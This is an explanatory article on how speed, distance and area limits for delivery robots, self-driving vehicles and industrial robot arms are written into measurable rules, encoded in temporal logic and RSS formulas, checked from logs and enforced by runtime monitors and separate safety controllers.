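# How safety limits on robots and self-driving vehicles are checked and enforced

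## What is a safety limit on a robot or vehicle, and what does checking it require?

Governments and standards bodies limit how fast robots, self-driving vehicles and drones may move, how close they may come to people, and where and in what conditions they may operate. A limit works only if someone can find out whether a machine kept to it and can act when it did not. Regulators of ordinary cars have spent decades developing ways to do this, mostly by testing brakes, tyres and other hardware on new vehicles. Self-driving machines need more than hardware tests because much of their safety depends on how they behave, and a software change can quickly alter that behaviour.

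### Terms

A physical AI system is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world under software control, such as a robot vacuum cleaner. According to Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI*, these machines pose a special difficulty because a mistaken output can turn into movement before anyone has looked at it. A safety limit is a bound on a machine's behaviour set by a law, permit or standard, such as the 30 km/h limit outside a school.

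An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. The equipment that drives a robotaxi is an ADS, but cruise control is not, because it leaves the steering to a person. The US federal regulator of vehicle safety, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2020), takes its definition from the engineering body SAE International and counts a system as an ADS even if it can drive only in some places. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of places, roads, speeds, weather and times for which the maker designed it or an authority permitted it. An airport shuttle that runs on one fixed loop, below 25 km/h and never in snow, has a small ODD.

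Three more terms describe what people outside a machine can learn about it and do to it. Observability is how well they can work out what the machine did, and why, from the data it gives out. A washing machine that displays an error code is more observable than one that just stops. Telemetry is data that a machine sends to its operator or to an authority while in use, such as a hire scooter's position and battery level. A machine can send a lot of telemetry without being very observable. If a scooter reports only its battery level, even every second, its operator can't tell from that data how fast it is going. A control interface is a channel through which people or software outside a machine can stop it, restrict it or give it new limits. The emergency stop button on an escalator is a simple example.

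### A speed cap and a closed street

Suppose a city caps delivery robots at 6 km/h on its pavements and bars them from Mill Street between 8:00 and 16:00 on school days. Governments have adopted or considered similar rules. METI, Japan's economy ministry, has described a change to the Road Traffic Act that lets small delivery robots share pedestrian paths at up to 6 km/h under remote human control. In California, San José Spotlight's *San Jose to develop regulations for delivery robots* reports a draft limit of 5 mph, about 8 km/h, on pavements and crossings. *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that officials in the Florida county considered restrictions on speed, idling and where robots may operate.

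A parent complains that a robot came down Mill Street much too fast at 8:40 on Tuesday. A city inspector has to find out whether it broke either limit.

The inspector first needs a measurable rule. The city has to specify whether the 6 km/h limit applies at every instant or on average over some distance, and whether a robot that crosses Mill Street at a junction counts as being on it. Otherwise, the inspector and the operator can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the robot complied. In the US, Congress required federal vehicle safety standards to be "stated in objective terms", which courts have read to mean that compliance should be judged by instrument measurements rather than opinions.

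A speed limit can't be checked without a signal that shows speed. Suppose a robot reports only its position, once every ten seconds, and two successive reports are 16.7 metres apart. Its average speed was 6 km/h, but it could have covered the first 7.5 metres in three seconds, at 9 km/h, and the rest at under 5 km/h. The reports would be the same if it had moved at a steady 6 km/h. Some rules require two signals at once. One of the larger robots in San José can travel at up to 20 mph in bikeways, so an inspector there couldn't judge whether 15 mph was allowed without knowing whether the robot was on the pavement.

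Checking a limit after the fact also requires a stored record. The robot's controller may read wheel speed many times a second and discard each reading after using it. If someone complains on Thursday about the robot's speed on Tuesday, nobody can check it unless the readings were saved. Stanford Law School recommends that the record cover near misses as well as accidents, since near misses reveal hazards before anyone gets hurt.

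Suppose the operator did keep a log, and it shows 5.8 km/h. The inspector still needs grounds to trust it, because it could be falsified or wrong by mistake. If a mechanic fitted wheels 10% larger than the software assumes, the log records a true speed of 6.4 km/h as 5.8. If the robot's clock runs 50 minutes slow, the log shows the 8:40 trip at 7:50, before the street closed. One remedy is a second instrument that does not depend on the first. NHTSA (2026) told Congress that it was researching independent "ground-truth" trip recorders for vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS).

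The inspector also needs access to the log. It is probably stored on the operator's servers, perhaps in a format that only the operator's engineers can read, and the operator may consider it a trade secret. Without a right of access and a usable format, the city learns only what the operator chooses to share, so even an accurate log does not help it enforce the law.

Finally, the inspector needs a way to act on the result, such as a fine, a suspended permit or a command that slows the robots down. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors created a permit programme for delivery devices on pavements, with administrative penalties of up to $1,000 per day for each violation. Enforcement also takes staff and money. Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026) reports that Miami-Dade's proposal to regulate food delivery robots failed after commissioners learned that regulation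 would cost more than the fees would bring in, which county code does not allow.

The same county can enforce speed limits on cars without this difficulty. Miami Today's *377,000 school speed zone citations net $23 million* (2026) covers a year of speed detection in 45 school zones. The limit there is a posted number, and the public authority's own system measures and records each car's speed, so nobody has to ask the driver for data. The authority can trace the number plate to someone who can pay the fine. The comparison is a little favorable to cars, because there are so many of them and the fines help to fund the system. Still, it suggests that a speed limit near a school is not inherently hard to enforce. The inspector on Mill Street lacks the equipment and legal powers to do it.

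An inspector could measure speeds on Mill Street with a radar gun. This check wouldn't rely on the operator's log at all, but it would cover only that street during that hour.

### Preventing, detecting and proving

The city can want three different things from its limits, and they draw on the six requirements differently.

One way to enforce a safety limit is to prevent violations. For example, a robot's controller can reject any command above 6 km/h, and a geofence, a boundary on the robot's digital map, can keep it off Mill Street until 16:00. Prevention requires a measurable rule and a reliable signal inside the machine, available within a fraction of a second, but it needs no inspector as long as it works.

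One purpose of checking a safety limit is to detect a violation as it happens, so that someone can cut it short. The speed of the response then matters. If an alert takes five seconds to reach a remote operator and bring the robot to a halt, a robot moving at 6 km/h will have travelled more than eight metres. That may be acceptable on an empty pavement. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 70 metres in the same time.

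A regulator may also want proof afterwards of whether a robot or vehicle stayed within a limit, for a fine, a court case or a decision about a permit. There may be weeks to gather that proof, but it depends heavily on having a record, reasons to trust the record and access to it.

Doing one of these well does not ensure the others. If a fleet's controllers work perfectly but keep no logs, the city cannot distinguish it from a fleet that nobody has measured. One fault can also make all three fail. If a robot's software places it one street east of its true position, the geofence does not stop it, no alert goes out, and the log records a lawful trip. Stanford Law School describes a similar case in a warehouse, where a safety layer checks a robot's proposed actions but relies on the same camera view, blocked by a pallet, as the software that proposed them.

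### Who checks what

Authorities have three main legal systems for applying limits to vehicles. They differ in who does the checking and when.

Under type approval, a public authority checks a design before the maker can sell it. A treaty known as the 1958 Agreement sets out the procedure (United Nations, 2016). The manufacturer submits a type of vehicle or part, and the approval authority, or a laboratory it designates as a "technical service", runs the tests in the relevant UN regulation. If the type passes, the authority approves it, and the manufacturer then certifies that each item it sells is identical to the approved one. The authority must also satisfy itself that the factory has adequate arrangements to keep production in line with the approved type. Other countries that apply the regulation accept the result without repeating the tests, so an approval from Britain's authority counts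 abroad (Vehicle Certification Agency, *UNECE Type Approval*, 2024). If products do not meet the technical requirements, the approving country must withdraw approval, temporarily or permanently, unless the fault is corrected within three months. In exceptional cases, it can allow up to three more months, unless another country that applies the regulation objects.

The European Union also uses type approval, and its experience suggests that checking the design is not enough. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2018), which rewrote the EU's framework, cites an assessment that the old rules needed market surveillance, meaning checks on vehicles already on sale, to complement approval. It also assigns one category of technical service the tests and inspections that monitor whether production still conforms.

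The United States uses self-certification for its federal vehicle standards. The maker certifies that its vehicle meets every applicable standard, and no agency approves the vehicle before sale. The maker does not have to run the government's own tests and can use simulation or engineering analysis instead, as long as it exercises "reasonable care". NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* describes how the agency's compliance office then checks vehicles. Each year the office selects vehicles, buys them from dealerships as a customer would, and pays independent laboratories to test them. An apparent failure starts an investigation, which can lead to a recall and, if the maker resists, to a public hearing and a formal finding of noncompliance.

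This arrangement is harder to apply to vehicles without human controls. The test for electronic stability control uses a machine that turns the steering wheel in a precise pattern, so it can't be run on a car without one. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that a maker could not validly certify a vehicle if the agency had no means of verifying compliance. NHTSA reversed itself in 2020, reasoning that the law requires makers to comply and to take care, but not to build cars that fit the government's test equipment. This is a reasonable reading of the statute and spares makers from adding a steering wheel just for the test, but it also lets them lawfully certify a vehicle that the agency cannot check by its published method. NHTSA has been working to close this gap by rewriting standards that it says assume a human driver, such as those for lighting and windscreen wipers.

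A larger gap is that federal standards mostly cover equipment, such as brakes, mirrors, tyres and seat belts, and not whether a vehicle drives well. In July 2026 the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said it planned to identify "behavioral competencies" for self-driving vehicles and tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Morrison wants makers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle passes.

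Operating permits fill some of that gap in the United States. A state checks the company and its proposed service, can set conditions on where, when and how the vehicles run, and can suspend or narrow the permit if the company breaks those conditions. California, which adopted new rules in 2026, is a prominent example. Cities often have less power than their residents might assume. NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren't Coming. They're Here* (2026), a guide from an association of city transport officials, advises cities to work out which laws limit their ability to regulate robotaxis and which laws they can still apply.

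In the delivery-robot example, the 6 km/h cap fits these systems better than the closure of Mill Street does. An approval authority could test the cap on a sample robot, or the maker could certify it. The closure applies at a place and time of day that the maker may not know about, so it belongs in a permit or a local law, and somebody has to check that the robot obeys it in use.

### Arguments for safety, and software that changes

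No test track can reproduce everything that a robot will meet on a pavement, so some regulators ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the delivery robot, the top claim might be that it does not exceed 6 km/h on any pavement in the city. The argument might be that the controller never commands more than 5.5 km/h and that the brakes keep the robot to that speed on the city's steepest hill. Track tests and brake measurements would be the evidence. A reviewer then looks for what is missing, such as a test of wet brakes with a full load.

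A safety case can cover far more than a pass-or-fail test, but the maker writes it, and its quality depends on how rigorously the reviewer questions it. The draft global regulation on automated driving that US officials published in the Federal Register requires a safety case. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the UN rules adopted in June 2026 add monitoring after deployment.

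Monitoring after deployment matters because a machine can change after it is inspected. Type approval relies on each product being identical to the approved one. For brake hoses, that depends on how the factory makes them. A delivery robot can leave the factory identical to the approved sample and behave differently a month later because of a new map or an over-the-air update, a software change that the operator sends through a wireless network. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots and vehicles that rely on remote computing, lists "controller-version drift" among the risks. It argues that nominal performance alone is not enough to judge a controller whose policies, maps or fallback decisions change through cloud services. In the safety case above, an update that raises the commanded speed to 6 km/h would remove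 the margin that the argument about hills relied on, even with the brakes unchanged.

A fault in shared software can also affect every vehicle that runs it, whereas a badly fitted brake hose may affect one vehicle in a thousand. Suppose all 400 robots in the city run software that ignores the switch to summer time. An inspector who tests one robot in February finds nothing wrong. From the end of March, every robot treats 8:00 as 7:00 and is free to use Mill Street during the hour when children are walking to school. In a similar case, Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, Claims Journal reports.

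Sharing also helps the inspector, who can learn about every robot with the same hardware, software, map and settings by carefully testing one of them. One update can also repair them all. But the test result applies only to the version tested, so the city has to know which version each robot was running at 8:40 on Tuesday, and test again when the version changes.

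## How is a written rule turned into a test that software can run?

The 6 km/h cap on delivery robots is easy to test because it sets a number for something the robot can measure. Many traffic rules are vaguer. Germany's road traffic regulations, for example, require drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead that they can stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. Software can't check this until someone decides how far is "far enough", how hard the vehicle ahead might brake, and which recorded signals to use.

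Lawmakers have a reason to avoid exact numbers. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues point out in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that courts must be able to decide cases when evidence is lacking. After an ordinary crash, nobody may be able to prove whether the gap between two cars was 31 metres or 36. A self-driving car records the traffic around it, so a more exact version of the rule can be used.

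### From legal text to formula

Maierhofer and colleagues, in Matthias Althoff's research group at the Technical University of Munich, work in four steps. They first collect all the legal sources on a subject, including court decisions and legal commentary. They then rewrite the rule as a precise sentence in ordinary language. Next they define the building blocks of that sentence, such as "in the same lane" and "in front of", so that software can work out from positions and speeds whether each one is true. For instance, one vehicle is in front of another if its rear bumper is further along the lane than the other's front bumper. Finally, they join the blocks into a logical formula. For following distance, the formula requires the car, at every moment, to keep a safe distance from any vehicle that is in the same lane and in front of it.

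Rewriting the rule in plain language before turning it into a formula lets a lawyer who doesn't read logic catch mistakes they would probably miss in the symbols.

Much of the work of turning a rule into a test goes into handling its exceptions. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) splits each German rule into a premise, which states when the rule applies and includes the exceptions, and a conclusion, which states what the driver must do. German law generally forbids passing on the right, but allows it in acceleration lanes, in lanes that split off from the main road, in dense traffic and on many urban roads. To apply the ban, software therefore needs data on the lane type, road type and traffic density, as well as the positions of the two cars. If the map fails to mark an acceleration lane, the test will report a lawful pass by a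 merging driver as a violation.

### Signal temporal logic

A formula for driving also has to handle time. Esterle and colleagues used linear temporal logic, which can express the order of events but not how long they last. Signal temporal logic adds time windows and works directly with measured quantities such as speed and distance. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes signal temporal logic as a popular way to specify what robots should do.

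Most of the rules here need only two of its operators. "Always" requires a condition to hold at every moment in a window, and "eventually within t seconds" requires it to hold at least once within t seconds. The cap on delivery robots becomes "always, speed is at most 6 km/h". A stopping rule might be "always, if the operator sends a stop command, then eventually within 3 seconds speed is below 0.5 km/h".

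Signal temporal logic also provides a robustness score, the margin by which a machine kept or broke a rule. For a speed cap of 6 km/h, the margin at any instant is 6 minus the speed. If a robot's readings are 5.2, 5.9 and 5.5 km/h, the margins are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5. The score for an "always" rule is the lowest margin, so the robot only just complied, with a score of 0.1. The score for an "eventually" rule is the highest margin, because the condition only has to hold once. If a robot counts as stopped below 0.5 km/h and its readings after a stop command are 4, 2 and 0.1 km/h, the margins are −3.5, −1.5 and +0.4, and it passes with a score of 0.4. When "and" joins two conditions, the software uses the lower margin, and when "or" joins them, it uses the higher one. Even a long formula therefore produces a single number, positive if the machine kept the rule and negative if it broke it.

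The score helps an inspector tell a marginal breach from a gross one, but it can mislead. For an "always" rule, it reflects only the worst instant, so a robot that exceeds the cap by 1 km/h for a second gets the same score as one that exceeds it by 1 km/h for an hour. Combining rules also requires a common scale, because taking the lower of two margins is meaningless when one is 0.1 km/h and the other is 2 metres.

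### Keeping a safe distance

To apply this to following distance, the software needs a formula for the safe gap. A widely used one comes from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), puts five common-sense rules into mathematical form, beginning with "Do not hit someone from behind."

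The formula considers a bad case. The car ahead brakes as hard as b_max. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond and may be accelerating at a rate of a until it does. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min. If v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car, the smallest safe gap is:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

(If this comes out negative, the required gap is zero.)

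Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it responds. It then needs another 55.1 metres to stop, for a total of 65.4 metres. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the rear car has to start at least 40.4 metres behind.

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at a steady 20 m/s, 46 metres behind a car moving at the same speed. Two seconds into the recording, a third car travelling at 22 m/s cuts in 30 metres ahead. The required gap falls to 35.1 metres because the new car ahead is faster and takes longer to stop, but the actual gap is only 30 metres.

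| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Required gap (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 40.4 | +5.6 |
| 1 | 46 | 40.4 | +5.6 |
| 2 | 30 | 35.1 | −5.1 |
| 3 | 32 | 35.1 | −3.1 |
| 4 | 34 | 35.1 | −1.1 |
| 5 | 36 | 35.1 | +0.9 |
| 6 | 38 | 35.1 | +2.9 |

The rule "always, the gap is at least d" gets a score of −5.1, so the software reports a violation. This result seems unfair, because the self-driving car kept a steady speed while another driver took away its safe gap.

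Maierhofer and colleagues deal with this by adding a grace period to their formula. For a set time after a vehicle cuts in, the car behind does not have to keep a safe distance from it. With a three-second grace period, the readings from 2 to 5 seconds do not count. The lowest remaining margin is +2.9, so the same recording now passes.

The car would also pass with a two-second grace period, but only because of the timing of the readings. The gap is still too short when the grace period ends at 4 seconds, and it becomes long enough at about 4.6 seconds, before the next reading at 5 seconds. A recorder that took ten readings per second would have captured half a second of violation.

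RSS itself is less strict than the "always" rule. It treats a short gap as a dangerous situation that requires a proper response from the rear car. The rear car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car which does this will never hit the car ahead, as long as the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified this case and the case of two cars driving towards each other in the same lane. A test of RSS would therefore need to check the rear car's braking as well as the gap.

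### Who chooses the numbers?

The result depends heavily on the values in the formula. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap at 20 m/s drops from 40.4 metres to 22, and the whole recording passes without any grace period. If there is no upper limit on the front car's braking, the formula treats that car as standing still and requires 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this much caution would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They argue that regulators should set reasonable values, which could differ for wet or icy roads and for human and robotic drivers. Giving regulators this job seems right, because otherwise each maker could set its own following distance through the braking values it chose.

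Other researchers have used somewhat different formulas for the same duty. *SanDRA* (2025) checks driving decisions proposed by a language model. It checks the German rule separately because putting the rule in the model's prompt would leave the model to interpret it. Its formula leaves out the rear car's possible acceleration and gives 35 metres with the values above. German drivers also have a rule of thumb, "half the speedometer", under which a car at 72 km/h should stay 36 metres behind. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) chose its braking value so that RSS would roughly match that rule of thumb. At 100 km/h, its formula gives about 48 metres and the rule of thumb gives 50.

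The creators of RSS present it as an interpretation of the duty of care, the tort-law principle that people should take reasonable care not to harm others. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that RSS has no legal basis because it does not derive from any national law. For following distance, the practical difference can be small, about 5 metres in the example above. The objection matters more to an authority that wants to issue a fine, because a car that breaks the RSS limit has not necessarily broken the law unless the authority has adopted that limit.

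### Which traffic laws have researchers encoded?

Maierhofer and colleagues have encoded nine German motorway rules as formulas. The rules cover such things as following distance, speed limits, unnecessary braking, driving slowly enough to impede traffic, reversing, and leaving a lane free for emergency vehicles in a traffic jam. The researchers checked the formulas against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles.

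Rules for intersections are harder to turn into tests. The Munich group gave each traffic sign a priority number for each direction of travel, so software can work out who goes first by comparing two numbers. To simplify the problem, the group left out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and signals from police officers, and assumed that the car had an unobstructed view. These are large omissions, and intersections matter for safety. According to 2019 German figures cited by Maierhofer and colleagues, mistakes over priority caused 17.6% of car accidents, and manoeuvres such as turning, reversing and joining traffic caused another 18.9%. Following too closely, for which the formulas are much better developed, caused 16.1%.

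Work on other countries' laws has also been selective. *No driver, No Regulation?* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) examines the road traffic chapter of China's traffic safety regulations, in which 25 of the 49 articles concern how people drive motor vehicles. Of these 25, eleven restrict speed, twelve regulate actions such as overtaking, four deal with right of way and three with distance, with some overlap. Many of the requirements are clear enough to encode, but the regulations forbid drivers to "hinder" others in certain situations without defining the word. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* reports that Karimi and Duggirala encoded some rules from California's driver's manual and tried them in a simulator. More recently, researchers have begun to use language models to translate traffic rules into logic. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications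 in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, includes an example from 2024.

### How often do human drivers break the encoded rules?

Running the formulas on recordings of ordinary drivers helps check both the drivers and the formulas. Esterle and colleagues did this with public recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China. Drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time in the German recordings and about 4% of the time in the Chinese ones. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little distance to the vehicle behind. Drivers were better at taking turns where a lane ended (a zipper merge). About 1% of vehicles in the German recordings and just over 2% in the Chinese ones failed to do so.

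The number of violations found depends on how the rule is defined. Esterle and colleagues found many more violations of safe distance than an earlier study had. They attribute the difference to including the driver's reaction time, set at one second. Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues wrote the RSS rules in signal temporal logic in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* (2019) and ran them on a selection of traffic scenarios. With the vehicle parameters and response times they chose, violations were "not frequent".

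If a quarter of human lane changes fail a test, people may often drive illegally, or the test may be stricter than the law as courts apply it. The recordings alone can't show which. Esterle and colleagues suggest that a violation rate near 100% probably means the formula is wrong, and their trial runs did reveal mistakes in some definitions. They divided the time in violation by the time the rule applied, so that a rule that seldom applies would not seem to be always obeyed. Comparing fleets takes even more care, because their vehicles drive in different places and traffic conditions.

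### "Reasonable" and other vague words

Sometimes a court has already put a number on a vague legal term. German law requires a driver who overtakes to go "substantially" faster than the other vehicle, and a court has set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used 10 km/h for those too. Where the law gives no number, researchers have had to choose one. For the exceptions that apply in dense traffic, Esterle and colleagues counted traffic as dense if at least eight other vehicles were within 20 metres. This definition is workable, but no legislature or court has approved it.

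Another method is to list the acceptable reasons for an action. German law restricts braking hard without a compelling reason. Maierhofer and colleagues define the situations in which braking is acceptable, such as when the car is too close to the vehicle ahead, and treat all other hard braking as unnecessary. Such a list is easy to check but bound to be incomplete. If a police officer waved down a car on an empty motorway and the car braked hard, the software would report a violation.

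RSS handles "reasonable care" differently. A driver who had to allow for anything others might do could never drive, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn reasonable assumptions about other drivers into limits in the formula, such as the hardest braking to expect from the car ahead. Somebody still has to decide whether 8 m/s² is a reasonable figure, but that judgment is now confined to a few numbers that a regulator can publish and people can argue about.

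### Rules that conflict

Traffic rules can conflict, leaving a car unable to obey them all. German law gives traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway the right of way. It also requires drivers in a continuing lane to let in vehicles from a lane that ends, one at a time, which is called a zipper merge. Esterle and colleagues point out that the regulations do not make the zipper merge an exception to the right of way, so the two rules contradict each other. Human drivers manage anyway, and when they crash, courts often divide the blame. Software that checks both rules could report a violation whatever the car does.

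*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to specify which rule takes priority when rules conflict. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule has a measure of how badly a car has broken it, and software uses these measures and the order to rank the car's options. The company nuTonomy used rulebooks on its self-driving cars.

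Suppose a parked van blocks a lane next to a solid centre line. The car could squeeze past with 20 centimetres to spare, cross the line by half a metre, or wait. The rulebook ranks keeping clear of obstacles highest, then staying behind the solid line, then reaching the destination. Under this ranking, crossing the line is better than squeezing past, but waiting is best because it breaks only the lowest rule, so the car would wait until somebody moved the van. Its maker could rank reaching the destination above staying behind the line, but that would allow the car to cross solid lines whenever doing so helped it get there. An exception for blocked lanes would be safer.

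A rulebook need not rank every pair of rules. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives an example with six rules, in which some have equal priority and others are "incomparable", meaning that they rank neither above, below nor equal to each other. If one option is better on one of two incomparable rules and worse on the other, the rulebook may not determine which option to take. A maker therefore doesn't have to rank rules without a good basis for doing so, but an inspector has no clear answer in those cases.

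Rulebooks would also help an inspector by showing which violations the maker chose to accept and why. But they do not make the maker's ranking of the rules lawful. For the zipper merge, German law would still need to specify which rule takes priority.

### Testing a car while it drives

Yu and colleagues distinguish between checking a rule offline, on a complete recording, and checking it online, as the car drives. Offline checks are easier because the software can look at what happened next. If a car moves to the right, the recording will show whether it only changed lanes or went on to pass someone on the right. Software that checks rules while a machine operates, known as a runtime monitor, can use only past and present data and the car's planned actions. Yu and colleagues designed their monitor to use those plans so that the car could change a decision before it broke a rule.

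*SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) presents a runtime monitor that also allows for uncertainty. It can check a rule such as "the probability of keeping a safe distance over the next ten seconds must exceed 99%". The user first gives the software sensor readings paired with the true values, and the software estimates how large the errors tend to be. For each new reading, it generates many possible true values, runs the formula on each, and counts how often the car keeps the rule.

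In one simulated drive, this method detected a danger that a simpler check missed. The car was within 0.3 metres of its intended position in the lane, as required. But it was unclear where some pedestrians would go, and the estimated probability of avoiding a collision over the next ten seconds fell to 94%, below the required 99%. The car slowed down and left more room.

Quansah and Bonnah also tried the monitor in a real self-driving car. They put a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that costs about $55, in the boot and had it check 60 rules during a two-hour drive of 87 km on city streets and highways. Data arrived 85 times per second, so the computer had 11.76 milliseconds to check all 60 rules each time. Over 612,000 rounds, it took 9.57 milliseconds on average and 11.09 at most, so it never missed the deadline. It reported 23 violations. Three occurred when the estimated probability of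 avoiding a collision fell too low as the car merged in dense traffic.

This is good evidence that cheap hardware can check dozens of rules fast enough for a moving car, but much weaker evidence that the monitor's reports were correct. Quansah and Bonnah do not compare the 23 reported violations with an independent record of the drive, so some may have been false alarms, and the monitor may have missed others. They also do not list the 60 rules, which makes it hard to know whether 23 is a lot.

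### Getting the data out

The formulas require signals that often aren't available. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, ran into this problem with Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware's planning software produces a path of points, each with a target speed, and its controller computes the steering and acceleration needed to follow them. Ishii proved that, under certain conditions, a simplified model of the vehicle would stay close to its path and could reach the next point at about the target speed. Ishii then had to check whether the real controller met those conditions.

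For this, Ishii needed the target speed at the point the controller was steering towards. The controller did not output it, so Ishii changed the code to publish that speed, along with the point's position and the vehicle's position, heading and speed. Ishii could do this because anyone can modify Autoware. An inspector who wanted the same data from a company's private software would need the company to make the change.

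Ishii then ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, in Tokyo, in each of two simulators, and divided the recordings into overlapping stretches, roughly 2,700 from the simpler simulator and 2,000 from the more realistic one. Ishii checked whether the controller met the conditions throughout each stretch and whether the car reached its target. In both simulators, the car reached its target in every stretch where the controller met all the conditions, whatever tolerance Ishii used.

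Failing the test was a less reliable sign of trouble. In the simpler simulator, with a tolerance of 0.2 metres for position and 0.8 m/s for speed, the car broke a condition and missed the target in 5.7% of stretches, and broke a condition but still reached the target in 1.1%. When Ishii loosened the speed tolerance to 3.2 m/s, the first figure fell to 1.5% and the second rose to 4.5%, so the car reached the target in three-quarters of the stretches where it broke a condition.

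Seven tasks in the simpler simulator and 19 in the other produced no logs because of planning or control failures, so the test could not cover those runs, which may have been among the worst.

### What does a reported violation prove?

A reported violation means that recorded data failed a formula under the settings someone chose. Showing that a car broke the law or put anyone in danger requires further evidence.

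One reason is measurement error. In the example of the car that cuts in, the margin at 4 seconds is −1.1 metres. If the distance sensor can be off by 2 metres, the true gap may have been long enough. An error of that size can't explain the margin of −5.1 metres at 2 seconds, but a small error in speed could, because the required gap depends on speed. If the self-driving car was travelling at 19 m/s and its log showed 20, the required gap was only 29.5 metres, and the actual gap of 30 was sufficient. An inspector would have to know how accurate both sensors were before relying on either result.

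The formula may also differ from the law, or leave out an exception that a court would recognise. Even an accurate report of a short gap doesn't establish who was at fault. Here the car that cut in created the gap, but to see that, an inspector would need a record of that car's movements as well as the self-driving car's speed and braking.

A report with no violations covers only the rules and road users that someone has encoded. Under the Munich group's intersection rules, for example, a car could turn across a cyclist's path and still pass every test.

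## How is a machine kept inside a limit while it is moving?

To keep a moving machine inside a limit, software or hardware has to change or block commands that would break the limit before they reach the motors. Engineers call this runtime enforcement. A runtime monitor alone can only report that the machine has broken a limit or is about to. A speed cap is simple to enforce because the controller only has to refuse or reduce any command above it. Distance limits are harder because no machine can stop instantly, so it has to start slowing down before it reaches the limit.

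### Why use a separate safety controller?

Software that plans a robot's movements may include a neural network with billions of parameters, and nobody can test how it will respond to every scene. A safety controller that only compares a few measurements with a few limits can be small enough for engineers to check thoroughly. If every command to the motors has to pass through this controller, the limit can hold even when the planner's command is unsafe. The maker can also update the planner without proving again that the machine stays within its limits, as long as the update doesn't change the safety controller, sensors or brakes.

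The safety controller should also keep working when the planner's computer fails. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company added a dedicated industrial computer to its humanoid robot, Digit, to intervene if the main control system had a software bug or made a bad decision. The chip company NVIDIA sells a robot computer whose safety processor has its own power, clocks and connections and is physically isolated from the part that runs AI software.

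A safety controller can accept or refuse a command. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review of research on such checks, also lists modifying the command, replacing it with a fallback such as a safe stop, and referring the decision to a person. The best response depends on how much time is left. A remote operator may have time to decide whether a parked robot should enter a closed street, but not whether a moving arm should brake for a hand.

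### Keeping a robot arm away from people

Factories have traditionally put robot arms behind fences. Speed and separation monitoring lets people and robots share a space instead. Sensors measure the distance between them, and the robot slows down or stops before a person can reach it. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, includes this method in its 2025 edition.

The required gap, known as the protective separation distance, allows for a person walking straight towards the robot while the robot moves towards the person:

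S = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C

Here v_h is the person's speed and v_r is the robot's. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is the distance it covers while braking. C combines the standard's separate allowances for measurement errors and for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect it.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 1.0 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The allowances total 0.2 metres. The person covers 0.64 metres in the 0.4 seconds before the arm stops, and the arm covers 0.1 metres before it starts braking. The required gap is therefore 0.64 + 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 metres.

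Changing one condition at a time shows how much each matters:

| Condition | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1.09 |
| Arm moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes equally hard | 0.69 |
| Person runs at 2.5 m/s | 1.45 |
| System takes 0.3 s to react | 1.61 |
| Arm's brakes are half as strong | 1.72 |

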